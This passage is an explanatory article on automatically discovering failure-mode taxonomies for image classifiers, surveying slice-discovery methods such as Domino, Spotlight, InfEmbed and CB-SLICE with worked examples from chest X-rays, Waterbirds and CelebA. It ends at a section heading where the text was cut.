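# Automatic discovery of failure-mode taxonomies for neural networks

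## What a failure-mode taxonomy is and how one is built

A failure-mode taxonomy is a list of named categories that describe where a neural network goes wrong. Each category is a failure mode, meaning a kind of input that a person can describe in words and on which the network errs markedly more often than usual. For example, "flies on flowers" is a failure mode if the network often mistakes such flies for bees. The list may be flat or have levels, with "flower" and "snow" grouped under "unusual background". Engineers use these lists to decide what data to collect next and where not to rely on a model. People used to compile them by reading errors one at a time, but researchers have been automating the work since the late 2010s.

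*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a failure mode in a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The network's overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a visible chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, but only 0.77 for those without one. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives are in danger and whom a screening tool is meant to find.

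This was not visible in the overall figure, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. An average weights each group by its size, so a small group has little effect on it.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) put 6,048 yes/no questions about chest X-rays to five open models that take an image and a question and answer in text. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of 432 collapsed lungs, although HuatuoGPT-Vision detected 64% of infiltrations, another lung finding. Their overall accuracy gave some warning, since it was only 53% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The average was more misleading for the two best models, because it favored the one that was worse at diagnosing collapsed lungs. MedGemma led Lingshu by 70% to 62% overall,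 but it detected 38% of the collapsed lungs and Lingshu detected 67%. On a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each collapse, Lingshu led again, by 81% to 71%, on a score that also counts false alarms.

### From a pile of errors to a diagnosis

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by looking through the network's mistakes. This kind of manual review can be very thorough. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five experts reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one classifier made on part of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 298 cases, the prediction was right or debatable, or the dataset's label was faulty. The panel sorted the other 378 into four categories. The largest, at 64%, was confusion between two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.

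Few teams could repeat that manual review for every model they train. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) objected that it is slow, needs trained experts and is inconsistent, since the same reviewer may classify the same error differently on another day. They automated the sorting and ran it on 962 models, but still largely used the panel's categories.

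To tell whether a feature shared by many errors marks a failure mode, one also has to count the correct answers that share it. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 images wrong, and 60 of those 500 show snow. If 1,200 of the 10,000 images show snow, snow is as common among the errors as in the whole set, and the classifier does no worse on snowy images. If only 200 show snow, the classifier fails on 30% of them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) used a random sample of misclassified images as the weak baseline in a study with 15 participants. The participants formed correct hypotheses about the model less often from that sample than from groups that an algorithm had put together.

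Medical auditors commonly take the shortcut of splitting their data by recorded attributes such as age and sex. As *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, this approach misses any property that nobody recorded. It can also mislabel a failure. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between male and female patients in pneumothorax detection and found that it was no longer significant when both groups had equal shares of chest drains. Engineers using a taxonomy with the entry "sex" would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

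### The working vocabulary

A slice is any subset of the data, and an error slice is one with an unusually high error rate. Slice discovery means finding error slices automatically, without labels identifying which groups to examine. A good slice is also coherent, meaning its members share one property that a person can describe. Often that property has a spurious correlation with a label: it tends to occur with the label in the training data but doesn't define it, like a chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

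Most methods compare images through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, places images and texts in one embedding space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that, for each batch of N pairs, training pulls the embeddings of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairings apart. The phrase "a bird in a forest" therefore lands near pictures of birds in forests, and a group of images that the tested model gets wrong can be named after the text closest to it. A captioning model can also describe images, by writing a sentence about each one.

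### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, recur throughout this field because their failure modes are known in advance, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also trained networks to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

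Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, was 60.0% and 41.1% respectively. As with the X-rays, the arithmetic explains the gap. Waterbirds on land carry about 1.2% of the weight in the average, so a network can get 40% of them wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

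Slice discovery is easier on Waterbirds than it would be on real data. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test sets so that they could measure the rare groups reliably. By the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), the validation set holds 133 waterbirds on land, whereas a split with the training proportions would have held about 14. Three landbird species are also mislabeled as waterbirds, an error that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrected before repeating its tests. Success on slice discovery benchmarks is a minimum requirement, since, according to *GH-ESD* (2025), they still consist mainly of simplified correlations like the one in Waterbirds.

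### Error rate and error coverage

Two numbers describe how much a category matters. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, define them for a category C within a dataset S:

$$\text{error rate}(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{images in } C} \qquad \text{error coverage}(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{errors in } S}$$

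The base error rate is the error rate of the whole dataset, which in the snow example is 500/10,000 = 5%. The snow category has 200 images, of which 60 are errors, so its error rate is 60/200 = 30% and its error coverage is 60/500 = 12%. Error coverage equals the category's share of the data times the ratio of its error rate to the base error rate, which here is 2% × 6 = 12%.

The two measures pull in opposite directions, as three made-up categories from the same 10,000 images show.

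| Category | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage | Rate × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green cars from behind at dusk | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| Snow | 200 | 60 | 30% | 12% | 0.036 |
| Outdoor photographs | 6,000 | 390 | 6.5% | 78% | 0.051 |

The green cars are a pure category but a nearly useless one, because fixing them would remove only four errors, and those four may be due to chance. "Outdoor photographs" contains most of the errors mainly because it contains most of the images. Singla and colleagues rank categories by the product in the last column, and that product alone would put the outdoor photographs first. They also check each top-ranked category against two thresholds, an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the base rate and an error coverage above 20%, both measured within a single class. Outdoor photographs fail the first threshold. Snow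 passes it but would fail the second, though the cut-offs are a matter of choice.

A category can score high on both numbers and still explain nothing. The group "all misclassified images", for example, has an error rate and an error coverage of 100%. A category also needs a description that one could apply to an image without knowing whether the model got it right. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) set out the combined requirements early on: a useful slice is easy to understand, the model performs badly on it for reasons other than chance, and it is large enough to matter. The hand-made ImageNet categories meet these requirements only in part. The panel's 64% is an error coverage, but "confusion between similar classes" has no meaningful error rate, because an image enters the category only after the model has failed on it.

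How much worse a category looks also depends on what it is compared with. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares a slice with the whole population, while *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images that have an attribute with images of the same class that lack it. The choice makes little difference unless the category is large. Singla and colleagues found that a standard classifier errs on 41.8% of purses with no visible buckle, against 30.9% of all purses, and that purses with no visible buckle account for 64% of the purse errors. By the identity above, they make up about 47% of the class, and the error rate on the remaining purses is about 21%. The error rate on purses with no visible buckle is therefore about 11 points higher than on all purses, but about 21 points higher than on the remaining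 purses.

The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men. The network misclassifies 106 of them (41.1% accuracy), an error rate of 59% against 5.2% overall. Yet the group's error coverage, its share of all the network's errors, is only about a tenth. A method that finds only this failure mode, the best known in the field, therefore leaves about nine in ten errors unexplained.

### The steps, and the order they come in

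Most systems go through some version of the following sequence.

1. Collect errors, along with the correct answers for comparison. This normally calls for data that the network has not trained on, because networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues made no errors at all on its training images. It also pays to check the labels, given how many of the ImageNet "mistakes" were not mistakes.
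2. Group the errors.
3. Describe each group in words.
4. Test each description on fresh data. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, had an image generator produce new photographs of flies. A classifier failed on 0.48% of them in general and on 4.11% when the prompt put the fly on a flower.
5. Check stability, the degree to which a repeated run yields the same categories, and completeness, the share of the model's real failure modes that the taxonomy contains.
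6. Repair the model, for instance by adding training images from the worst categories, and see whether worst-group accuracy rises.

Grouping can come before or after describing. *HiBug2* (2025) calls these orders "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice". Early methods grouped first, and *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) did so with CLIP embeddings. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already tried a simple version on their X-rays, clustering the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. In the high-error cluster, 17% of cases had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference a radiologist could easily notice. The same procedure produced no useful separation on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. This is a risk whenever grouping comes first, because the clusters may not correspond to anything a person can name.

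Describing first avoids the problem, since every group starts out with a name. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) do this with keywords from captions in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. The difficulty then is the number of possible combinations. CelebA's 40 yes/no attributes yield 79,040 different three-attribute groups, four times the number of test images. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that both orders can only find failures present in the dataset, and it searches for failures of image generators by producing new test cases as it goes. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that descriptions written by a separate language-based model may fit the images but miss what caused the network to fail.

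The routes also differ in the labels they need. Slice discovery doesn't need group labels such as "waterbird on land", but most methods need the correct answer for each input to identify errors. For free-text answers, a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs, can replace the answer key. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) uses no correct answers and instead looks for erroneous agreement, where two inputs with different meanings receive the same output or nearly the same embedding. The model must then be handling at least one of the inputs wrongly.

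## Grouping errors by similarity and then naming the groups

Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino in 2022. Most later methods that group errors before naming them either extend Domino or are compared with it. Domino needs a classifier's predictions on a labeled validation set but no access to the network's internals. It embeds the images, groups them and picks a phrase for each group.

### Domino, step by step

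Domino first turns every image into a CLIP embedding. CLIP was trained on web images and represents X-rays poorly, so for those Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a similar model on 89,651 chest X-rays paired with their radiology reports.

Ordinary clustering of these embeddings would group images by content alone, whether or not the network gets them right. An obvious fix is to append each image's loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was, to its embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because one extra number has little effect among hundreds. They use an "error-aware mixture model" instead. It assumes that the images come from k hidden groups, and that each group has a typical embedding (a bell curve around a center), a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that make the observed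 data most likely, by maximizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here P(S_j) is the share of images in group j, and z, y and ŷ are an image's embedding, true label and predicted label. The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the image's content.

To see the effect of γ, suppose a network separates waterbirds from landbirds and each embedding is a single number. Group A contains waterbirds on water, with its center at 0, and the network predicts "landbird" for 10% of them. Group B contains waterbirds in forests, with its center at 3, and the network predicts "landbird" for 80% of them. The groups are equally large, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A new image shows a waterbird on a wooded lake. Its embedding is 1, and the network predicts "landbird". This embedding is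 e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely in group A as in group B, but the prediction is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as likely in group B as in group A. The true label cancels out because it is the same for every image, so the odds of B against A are 8^γ/4.5.

| γ | Odds of B against A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 2 | 14 | 93% |
| 10 | 240 million | almost 100% |

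With a low γ, the image joins others that look like it, most of which the network gets right. With a high γ, it joins others that the network gets wrong in the same way, even if they look different. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which seems extreme here only because the embedding is so short. Domino uses embeddings of up to 256 numbers and compresses longer ones to 128. If each of 128 numbers multiplied the odds of group A by 1.22, together they would multiply them by about 100 billion. That outweighs 8^10, or about one billion, so the image would go to A after all. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent and to raise it when the network does no worse on them than elsewhere.

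Because many of the groups Domino fits contain mostly correct answers, it fits 25 and keeps those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. This measure could miss a group with equal numbers of opposite mistakes, since the two mixes would match. Such groups are less likely because the fitting starts from the cells of the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of true and predicted label.

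To name a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For waterbirds in forests, this removes most of the information about waterbirds and leaves the information about forests. Domino then compares the remainder with the text embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the phrase with the largest dot product. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, they came from physicians' reports. The procedure always returns a phrase, even if the group has nothing in common or the right phrase is not on the list.

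In tests on natural images with planted failures, the right word or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. When the planted failure was a spurious correlation, simply splitting the images by confusion-matrix cell isolated it better than the mixture model did. For example, if nearly all the landbirds that a network mistakes for waterbirds are on water, the cell containing those mistakes is already the error slice and only needs to be named.

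### Other ways to form the groups

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, a method that predates Domino and clusters images by the tested network's own internal features. GEORGE then retrains the network to reduce the average loss of the worst cluster. This doesn't require naming the clusters, which are often hard to name. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) found that, on a dataset of faces, the images in each of GEORGE's high-loss clusters shared a label and little else.

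*Spotlight* searches the network's last hidden layer for a dense region where the loss is high, rather than dividing up the whole dataset. Each example gets a weight that is 1 at the region's center and falls to 0 with distance, and the algorithm moves and resizes the region to maximize the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least a set minimum, since otherwise the best region would contain only the single worst example. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the loss of the examples already covered and searches again. On a dataset of face images, the first three regions held profile views, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces. On Amazon reviews, one region contained reviews in Spanish, which an English-language model consistently classified as negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss, by contrast, were almost all mislabeled. Spotlight's weakness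 is that it can mix false alarms and misses in one region, because the loss does not distinguish between them.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that clustering is easier in few dimensions. Their method, *PlaneSpot*, compresses the network's features for one class to a two-dimensional map, adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a weighted third coordinate, and clusters the result. It ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors, which gives the same order as error rate times error coverage. Johnson and colleagues took the groups for their user study from PlaneSpot and Domino.

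*Barlow*, the method of Singla and colleagues, uses rules instead of clusters. It takes features from a second network trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, because people can interpret such features more easily. It picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the tested network fails, and uses them to fit a decision tree at most three levels deep. One rule concerned images that the tested network classified as Rhodesian ridgeback dogs. The network was wrong on 21% of these images overall, and on 32% of those where the "dog collar" feature was weak. A person has to work out that the feature represents a collar, using heatmaps and images altered to strengthen the feature.

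*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) fits a linear classifier in CLIP space to separate images the network gets right from those it gets wrong. The direction from one side to the other represents the failure, and captions that lie far along it can describe that failure. This method is simpler than a mixture model, but it can represent only one failure mode per class.

Coherence is only a by-product of the clustering in these methods. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* puts it into the objective directly. Its algorithm, *MCSD*, links each image to its nearest neighbors in embedding space and gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1. It then maximizes

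$$\sum_i w_i\,l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}$$

where l is the loss, q is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbors of image i and 0 otherwise, and λ plays a role like that of γ. A cap on the total weight keeps the slice small. Compactness is the average number of links per image inside the slice. If four images are all neighbors of one another, there are 12 links and the compactness is 3. If they form two unrelated pairs, there are 4 links and it is 1. MCSD had the highest compactness on a standard benchmark, but that was to be expected of the method that maximizes it. The better evidence is that it beat Domino by 9 to 11 percentage points at recovering planted failures. Because it needs only a loss, it also works for tasks other than classification, such as detecting objects in driving scenes.

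### Errors with the same cause in the training data

How alike two images look is not a reliable guide to whether a network fails on them for the same reason. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a coherent group as one whose images are "wrong for the same reason". Its method, *InfEmbed*, groups test images that the same training images influence in similar ways. It measures this with influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image were removed and the network retrained. Comparing influences across an entire training set would be slow, so InfEmbed compresses each test image's influences into a short embedding, typically of 100 numbers, and clusters the embeddings with k-means.

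The mathematics also explains why InfEmbed needs no weight like γ. If only the network's last layer counts, the similarity of two images is

$$(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\;\times\;x\cdot x'$$

where y is the true label written as a vector, p the predicted probabilities and x the network's features. The first factor compares the mistakes and the second compares the content. Take two waterbirds that the network classifies as landbirds with 90% confidence. For both, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), and the first factor is 1.62. Between one of them and a waterbird that the network classifies correctly with 90% confidence, it is only 0.18. Between one of them and a landbird with the opposite mistake, it is −1.62. Multiplying the factors sets the balance automatically, although users can no longer adjust it.

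Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to 5,000 ImageNet test images and found 25 groups that each had at least 25 images and an accuracy of at most 40%. One group combined vine snakes with analog clocks, which a method that compares image content would be unlikely to group. The training images that most harmed the model's predictions on this group all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. InfEmbed identifies the harmful training images, but the user has to work out which of their features matters, and the group counts as a failure mode in the sense used here only once someone has noticed the clock hands.

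The methods differ as much in where the words come from as in how they form groups.

| Method | What it compares | How groups form | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The network's own features | Clusters within each class | None needed |
| Barlow | Features of a second, robust network | Decision rules | A person, using heatmaps and altered images |
| Spotlight | The network's own features | Dense regions of high loss | A person |
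| Domino | CLIP embeddings | Mixture model with labels and predictions | CLIP, from a list of phrases |
| PlaneSpot | Two-dimensional map plus confidence | Mixture model | A person |
| Failure directions | CLIP embeddings | Linear boundary between right and wrong | CLIP, from captions |
| InfEmbed | Influence of training images | K-means | A person, using harmful training images |
| MCSD | CLIP embeddings | High loss plus many neighbor links | A person |

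### The name may not be the cause

CLIP's phrases may miss the cause of the errors, an objection Konforti and colleagues raise against names from any second model. In their example from Waterbirds, a network mistook a group of landbirds for waterbirds, and existing methods described the group with words for its background, such as "beach" and "ocean". Yet the network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the water can't be the whole explanation. For a group of misclassified women in CelebA, Domino's phrase pointed to "man", and the keyword method of Kim and colleagues returned "native". These individual examples don't show how often names mislead. Eyuboglu and colleagues had themselves warned that embeddings trained on web data may carry social biases into the descriptions.

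A group's name can be useful even if it doesn't identify the cause of the errors. If the network does badly on new photographs of landbirds at the beach, users should be careful with such photographs whatever the reason. The cause matters more for repairing the network, because adding pictures of beaches to the training data will achieve little if the errors come from wrong estimates of the birds' size.

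### CB-SLICE: names from inside the network

CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, avoids the second model by working with concept bottleneck models, whose intermediate outputs are already named concepts. The first stage of such a model estimates the probability that each concept in a list, such as "black bill" or "forest", is present in the image. The second stage predicts the class from those probabilities alone, so researchers can intervene by overwriting one of them and rerunning the second stage.

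CB-SLICE starts with the images that the network gets wrong and looks for error-prone concepts. For each concept it computes

$$T=(1-\hat c)\,D(\hat y_{0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c\,D(\hat y_{1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

where ĉ is the estimated probability of the concept, ŷ the original prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the network gives "medium size" a probability of 60%, passes it on as present, and predicts "waterbird" with 80%. Setting the concept to present changes nothing. Setting it to absent lowers "waterbird" to 30%, a divergence of 0.58, so T = 0.4 × 0.58 ≈ 0.23. CB-SLICE averages these scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

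The formula can give a low score to a concept on which the network is confidently wrong, because if the network is 99% sure that a concept is present, the effect of removing it counts for only 1%. Even so, on Waterbirds, keeping only the error-prone concepts gave clearly better groups than using all 116.

Next, CB-SLICE clusters the errors by their concept logits. A logit is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. The clustering uses a mixture model like Domino's, with two additional terms that favor groups whose members share true concepts and predicted concepts, so that each group reflects one pattern of concept errors.

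CB-SLICE names the groups through a second round of interventions. It overwrites one concept at a time and measures how much this changes the probability that an image belongs to its group. The concepts with the largest average effect become the group's keywords. CB-SLICE also labels each keyword with whether the network took the concept to be present or absent, and whether the network was right.

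One of the keywords for the misclassified landbirds was "medium size", which the network had predicted wrongly. About 94% of the images with that label show waterbirds, so the misjudged size pushed the network toward the wrong class. Fixing this kind of failure requires better recognition of the concept. In other groups the network got all the keywords right and still gave the wrong answer, which suggests that the combination was rare in training and that more examples of it are needed. In CelebA, for instance, only about 1.5% of the men are blond and don't have a big nose, compared with about 22% of the women.

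### Results and price

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with planted failures, using two ways of training the concept model. They matched each planted failure with the most similar group and checked that group's ten most typical images. Between 78% and 100% of these images belonged to the planted failure, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. GEORGE was the only method that matched CB-SLICE, and it did so only on a dataset of cats and dogs.

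Part of CB-SLICE's lead over Domino comes from how the comparison was set up. CB-SLICE groups only errors, while Domino groups all images. On one Waterbirds model, 76% of the images in CB-SLICE's matched groups belonged to the planted failure, compared with 24% for Domino. But the published accuracy figures imply that each of the two planted failures makes up, on average, about 24% of that model's errors and 3% of all its images. A random sample of errors would therefore have scored about as well as Domino. CB-SLICE also formed 7 to 16 groups per model, compared with 2 to 7 for Domino, which gave it more chances of a good match. The concept lists also contained the planted causes, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds and blond hair in CelebA. An engineer who doesn't yet know the failure can't be sure that the list includes its cause.

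The larger drawback of CB-SLICE is that it needs a concept model. Someone has to label the concepts or generate the labels with another model, as Konforti and colleagues did with CLIP for the cats and dogs. The concept models were also less accurate on the rare groups, which matter most. An ordinary network classified 75% of waterbirds on land correctly, while the two concept models classified 48% and 64% correctly. For dogs indoors, the figures were 76% for the ordinary network and 48% and 42% for the concept models. On the common groups, the difference was at most a few points. CB-SLICE therefore faithfully explains a network that fails more often, and perhaps differently, than the one an engineer wants to deploy. It suits teams that already use a concept model or mainly want to find problems in their data. Concept models can also be built on top of existing networks, which may narrow the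 accuracy gap.

### Chest X-rays with reports and metadata

The 2026 study *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* extends Domino to use the reports and metadata that hospitals store with their images. The method turns the technical metadata into short texts, then uses BioMedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, to embed the X-ray, the radiologist's report and these texts. It joins the three embeddings with equal weight and runs Domino's mixture model with γ = 10. To name an error slice, it looks for words that are more frequent in the slice's reports and metadata than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. In this step, the method uses BioMedCLIP only to check how well the words fit the images.

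The researchers planted three kinds of failure in classifiers trained on a public chest X-ray collection:

- a spurious correlation, in which medical devices such as tubes mostly appeared in images without a collapsed lung;
- a rare group, in which side views made up only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart;
- noisy labels, in which 30% of the abnormal frontal images had the wrong label.

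For each kind, they trained 100 small networks on samples of 1,000 images and tested them on 300 images, 20% of which belonged to the weak group. The table shows the average share of the ten most typical images that came from the planted failure. The last row gives this share among all misclassified images, without any grouping.

| Input to the grouping | Correlation | Rare group | Noisy labels |
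|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Report and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Metadata | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Image, report and metadata | 57% | 74% | 51% |
| No grouping | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Combining all the inputs was never the best choice. Metadata did so well on the rare group because it records whether an X-ray is a side view, so the input already contained the answer. This result would not carry over to a failure that no one had recorded. With noisy labels, grouping by image alone was no better than not grouping at all. The scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best of up to five groups in each run, and they could identify the best one only because they knew the answer.

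The words were more consistently useful. "Tube" and "line" pointed to the devices, and "lateral" to the side views. For noisy labels, the most distinctive word was "portable". It looks unrelated, but portable X-ray machines take frontal images, a connection a radiologist would see but an engineer might miss.

### Choosing the embedding and the number of groups

The first choice is whether to compare errors using the tested network's own features or those of an outside model. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP beat the network's own features by nearly 15 percentage points on natural images, but by much less when the failure was a spurious correlation. A network that relies on the background has to represent it, but may hardly represent a rare group that it never learned to recognize. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* reports that a network's own features separate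 right from wrong answers in much the same way as its confidence does, so they add little to it. Features from Inception, an ordinary image classifier trained on ImageNet, worked almost as well as CLIP's, which suggests that independence from the tested network's training data matters more than the link to text. However, CLIP can also supply the captions.

An outside model has to suit the images, though. Plumb and colleagues found that Domino recovered more planted failures than Spotlight on photographs but fewer on synthetic pictures of colored shapes, which are unlike most of CLIP's training images. You can check the fit by looking at a few groups before reading their names. If the members share only a label, as in GEORGE's clusters of faces, the embedding is probably a bad fit.

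The number or size of the groups matters just as much. With too few groups, separate failure modes merge, and a phrase naming the group may fit only half its images. Plumb and colleagues found that this merging explained a significant portion of the failures of all four methods they tested. With too many groups, each becomes too small to show a pattern. d'Eon and colleagues tried regions from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest had no visible theme and the largest included too much, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data, where they had to rely on summary statistics.

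Several methods have a rule for choosing the number of groups. PlaneSpot uses a statistical criterion that weighs how well the groups fit the data against how many there are. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding groups until the clustering loss stops falling. On a dataset of handwritten digits, this happened at 5 to 10 groups, about where the recovery of planted failures also leveled off. Wang and colleagues let users set a minimum group size and a maximum accuracy, and keep splitting groups until some meet both conditions or become too small. These thresholds are easier to set than a number of groups because they follow from what an engineer would consider worth fixing.

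A network can have failure modes even when a method finds no groups. In the chest X-ray study, more than half of the runs with metadata alone and noisy labels produced no valid group, although the study had deliberately introduced a failure. Raising the weak group's share of the test set from 20% to 30% improved the results for every type of input, so the first remedy to try is more test data. Running a method at several settings also helps. Plumb and colleagues found that two minimum sizes for Spotlight did equally well on average but differed considerably in whether they caught broad or narrow failure modes.

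## Describing the errors first, with captions, keywords and tags

Describing the images before grouping them guarantees that every group has a name, but the search can find only failures that are described in the captions or tags.

### Captions that become new test images

Wiles and colleagues worked in this order in 2022. They tested a ResNet-50, a widely used type of image classifier, trained on ImageNet. For a class y, they looked for a description z that makes the classifier f fail more often than it does on that class in general:

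$$P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid z,\,y\big)\;>\;P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid y\big)$$

Here x is an image of the class. If y is "fly" and z is "it is on a flower", the left side is the failure rate for images of flies on flowers and the right side is the failure rate for images of flies in general. Ordinary datasets contain too few images of flies on flowers to measure this, so the researchers generated them with Imagen, an image generator. Their procedure has five steps.

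1. Imagen generates photographs from the name of the class alone. The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate. Only gross mistakes count, so a crayfish taken for a lobster is not a failure.
2. The failures go into groups by wrong label and, optionally, by visual similarity.
3. Flamingo, a captioning model, describes the failures in short sentences. Three example captions written by hand show it what to mention, such as the subject's position and the background.
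4. Imagen generates new photographs from each caption, and the classifier's failure rate on them is compared with the baseline.
5. If the rate has risen, each sentence of the caption gets a test of its own, and then the adjectives go. One caption mentioned a blurred green background and a yellow flower, and only "it is on a flower" remained.

| Class | Added description | All failures | One particular mistake |
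|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | On a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | In a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |
| Persian cat | Green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |

A flower in the image makes the classifier about 500 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee, but this mistake accounts for only about a sixth of its errors on images of flies with flowers.

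Generated images make it possible to measure such rare mistakes. When the prompt didn't mention a flower, it took 1.4 million images to find 20 flies that the classifier mistook for bees. ImageNet's test set has 50 images per class, and the classifier mistook none of its flies for bees. But the generated images are easier to classify than real ones. The classifier failed on 8% of the flies and 18% of the crayfish in the ImageNet test set, far more than on Imagen's images. The rates in the table are therefore useful for comparing descriptions, but not for predicting how often the classifier will fail in use.

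The generator can also cause apparent failures. Even for unambiguous prompts, Imagen draws the wrong object about 1.45% of the time, three times the baseline failure rate for flies. If the word "flower" in a prompt sometimes leads Imagen to draw a bee instead of a fly, the method counts a failure even though the classifier correctly labels the bee.

Real photographs avoid this problem. Wiles and colleagues collected 30 from Google Image Search for each of four queries and made sure each showed the right animal. The number of flies misclassified as bees rose from 0 for "fly" to 2 for "fly on flower", and the number of crayfish misclassified as chain-link fences rose from 0 to 4 when the query included a net. These increases are weak evidence that flowers or nets cause the mistakes. If they made no difference, both fly mistakes would still fall in the same set of 30 photographs about half the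 time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.49), and all four crayfish mistakes would do so about one time in nine (p ≈ 0.11).

A larger check covered 36 other pairs of true and mistaken class, using the first 100 search results per query and five ResNet-50s. In 30 pairs, the networks never made the mistake, with or without the added description. In the other six, the description raised the error rate. For example, the networks classified 1.1% of the results for robins as hummingbirds, but 10.3% of the results for robins in flight. This is better evidence than the 30 photographs, although the images came straight from the search engine, so some may have shown a different bird.

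### Keywords and the CLIP score

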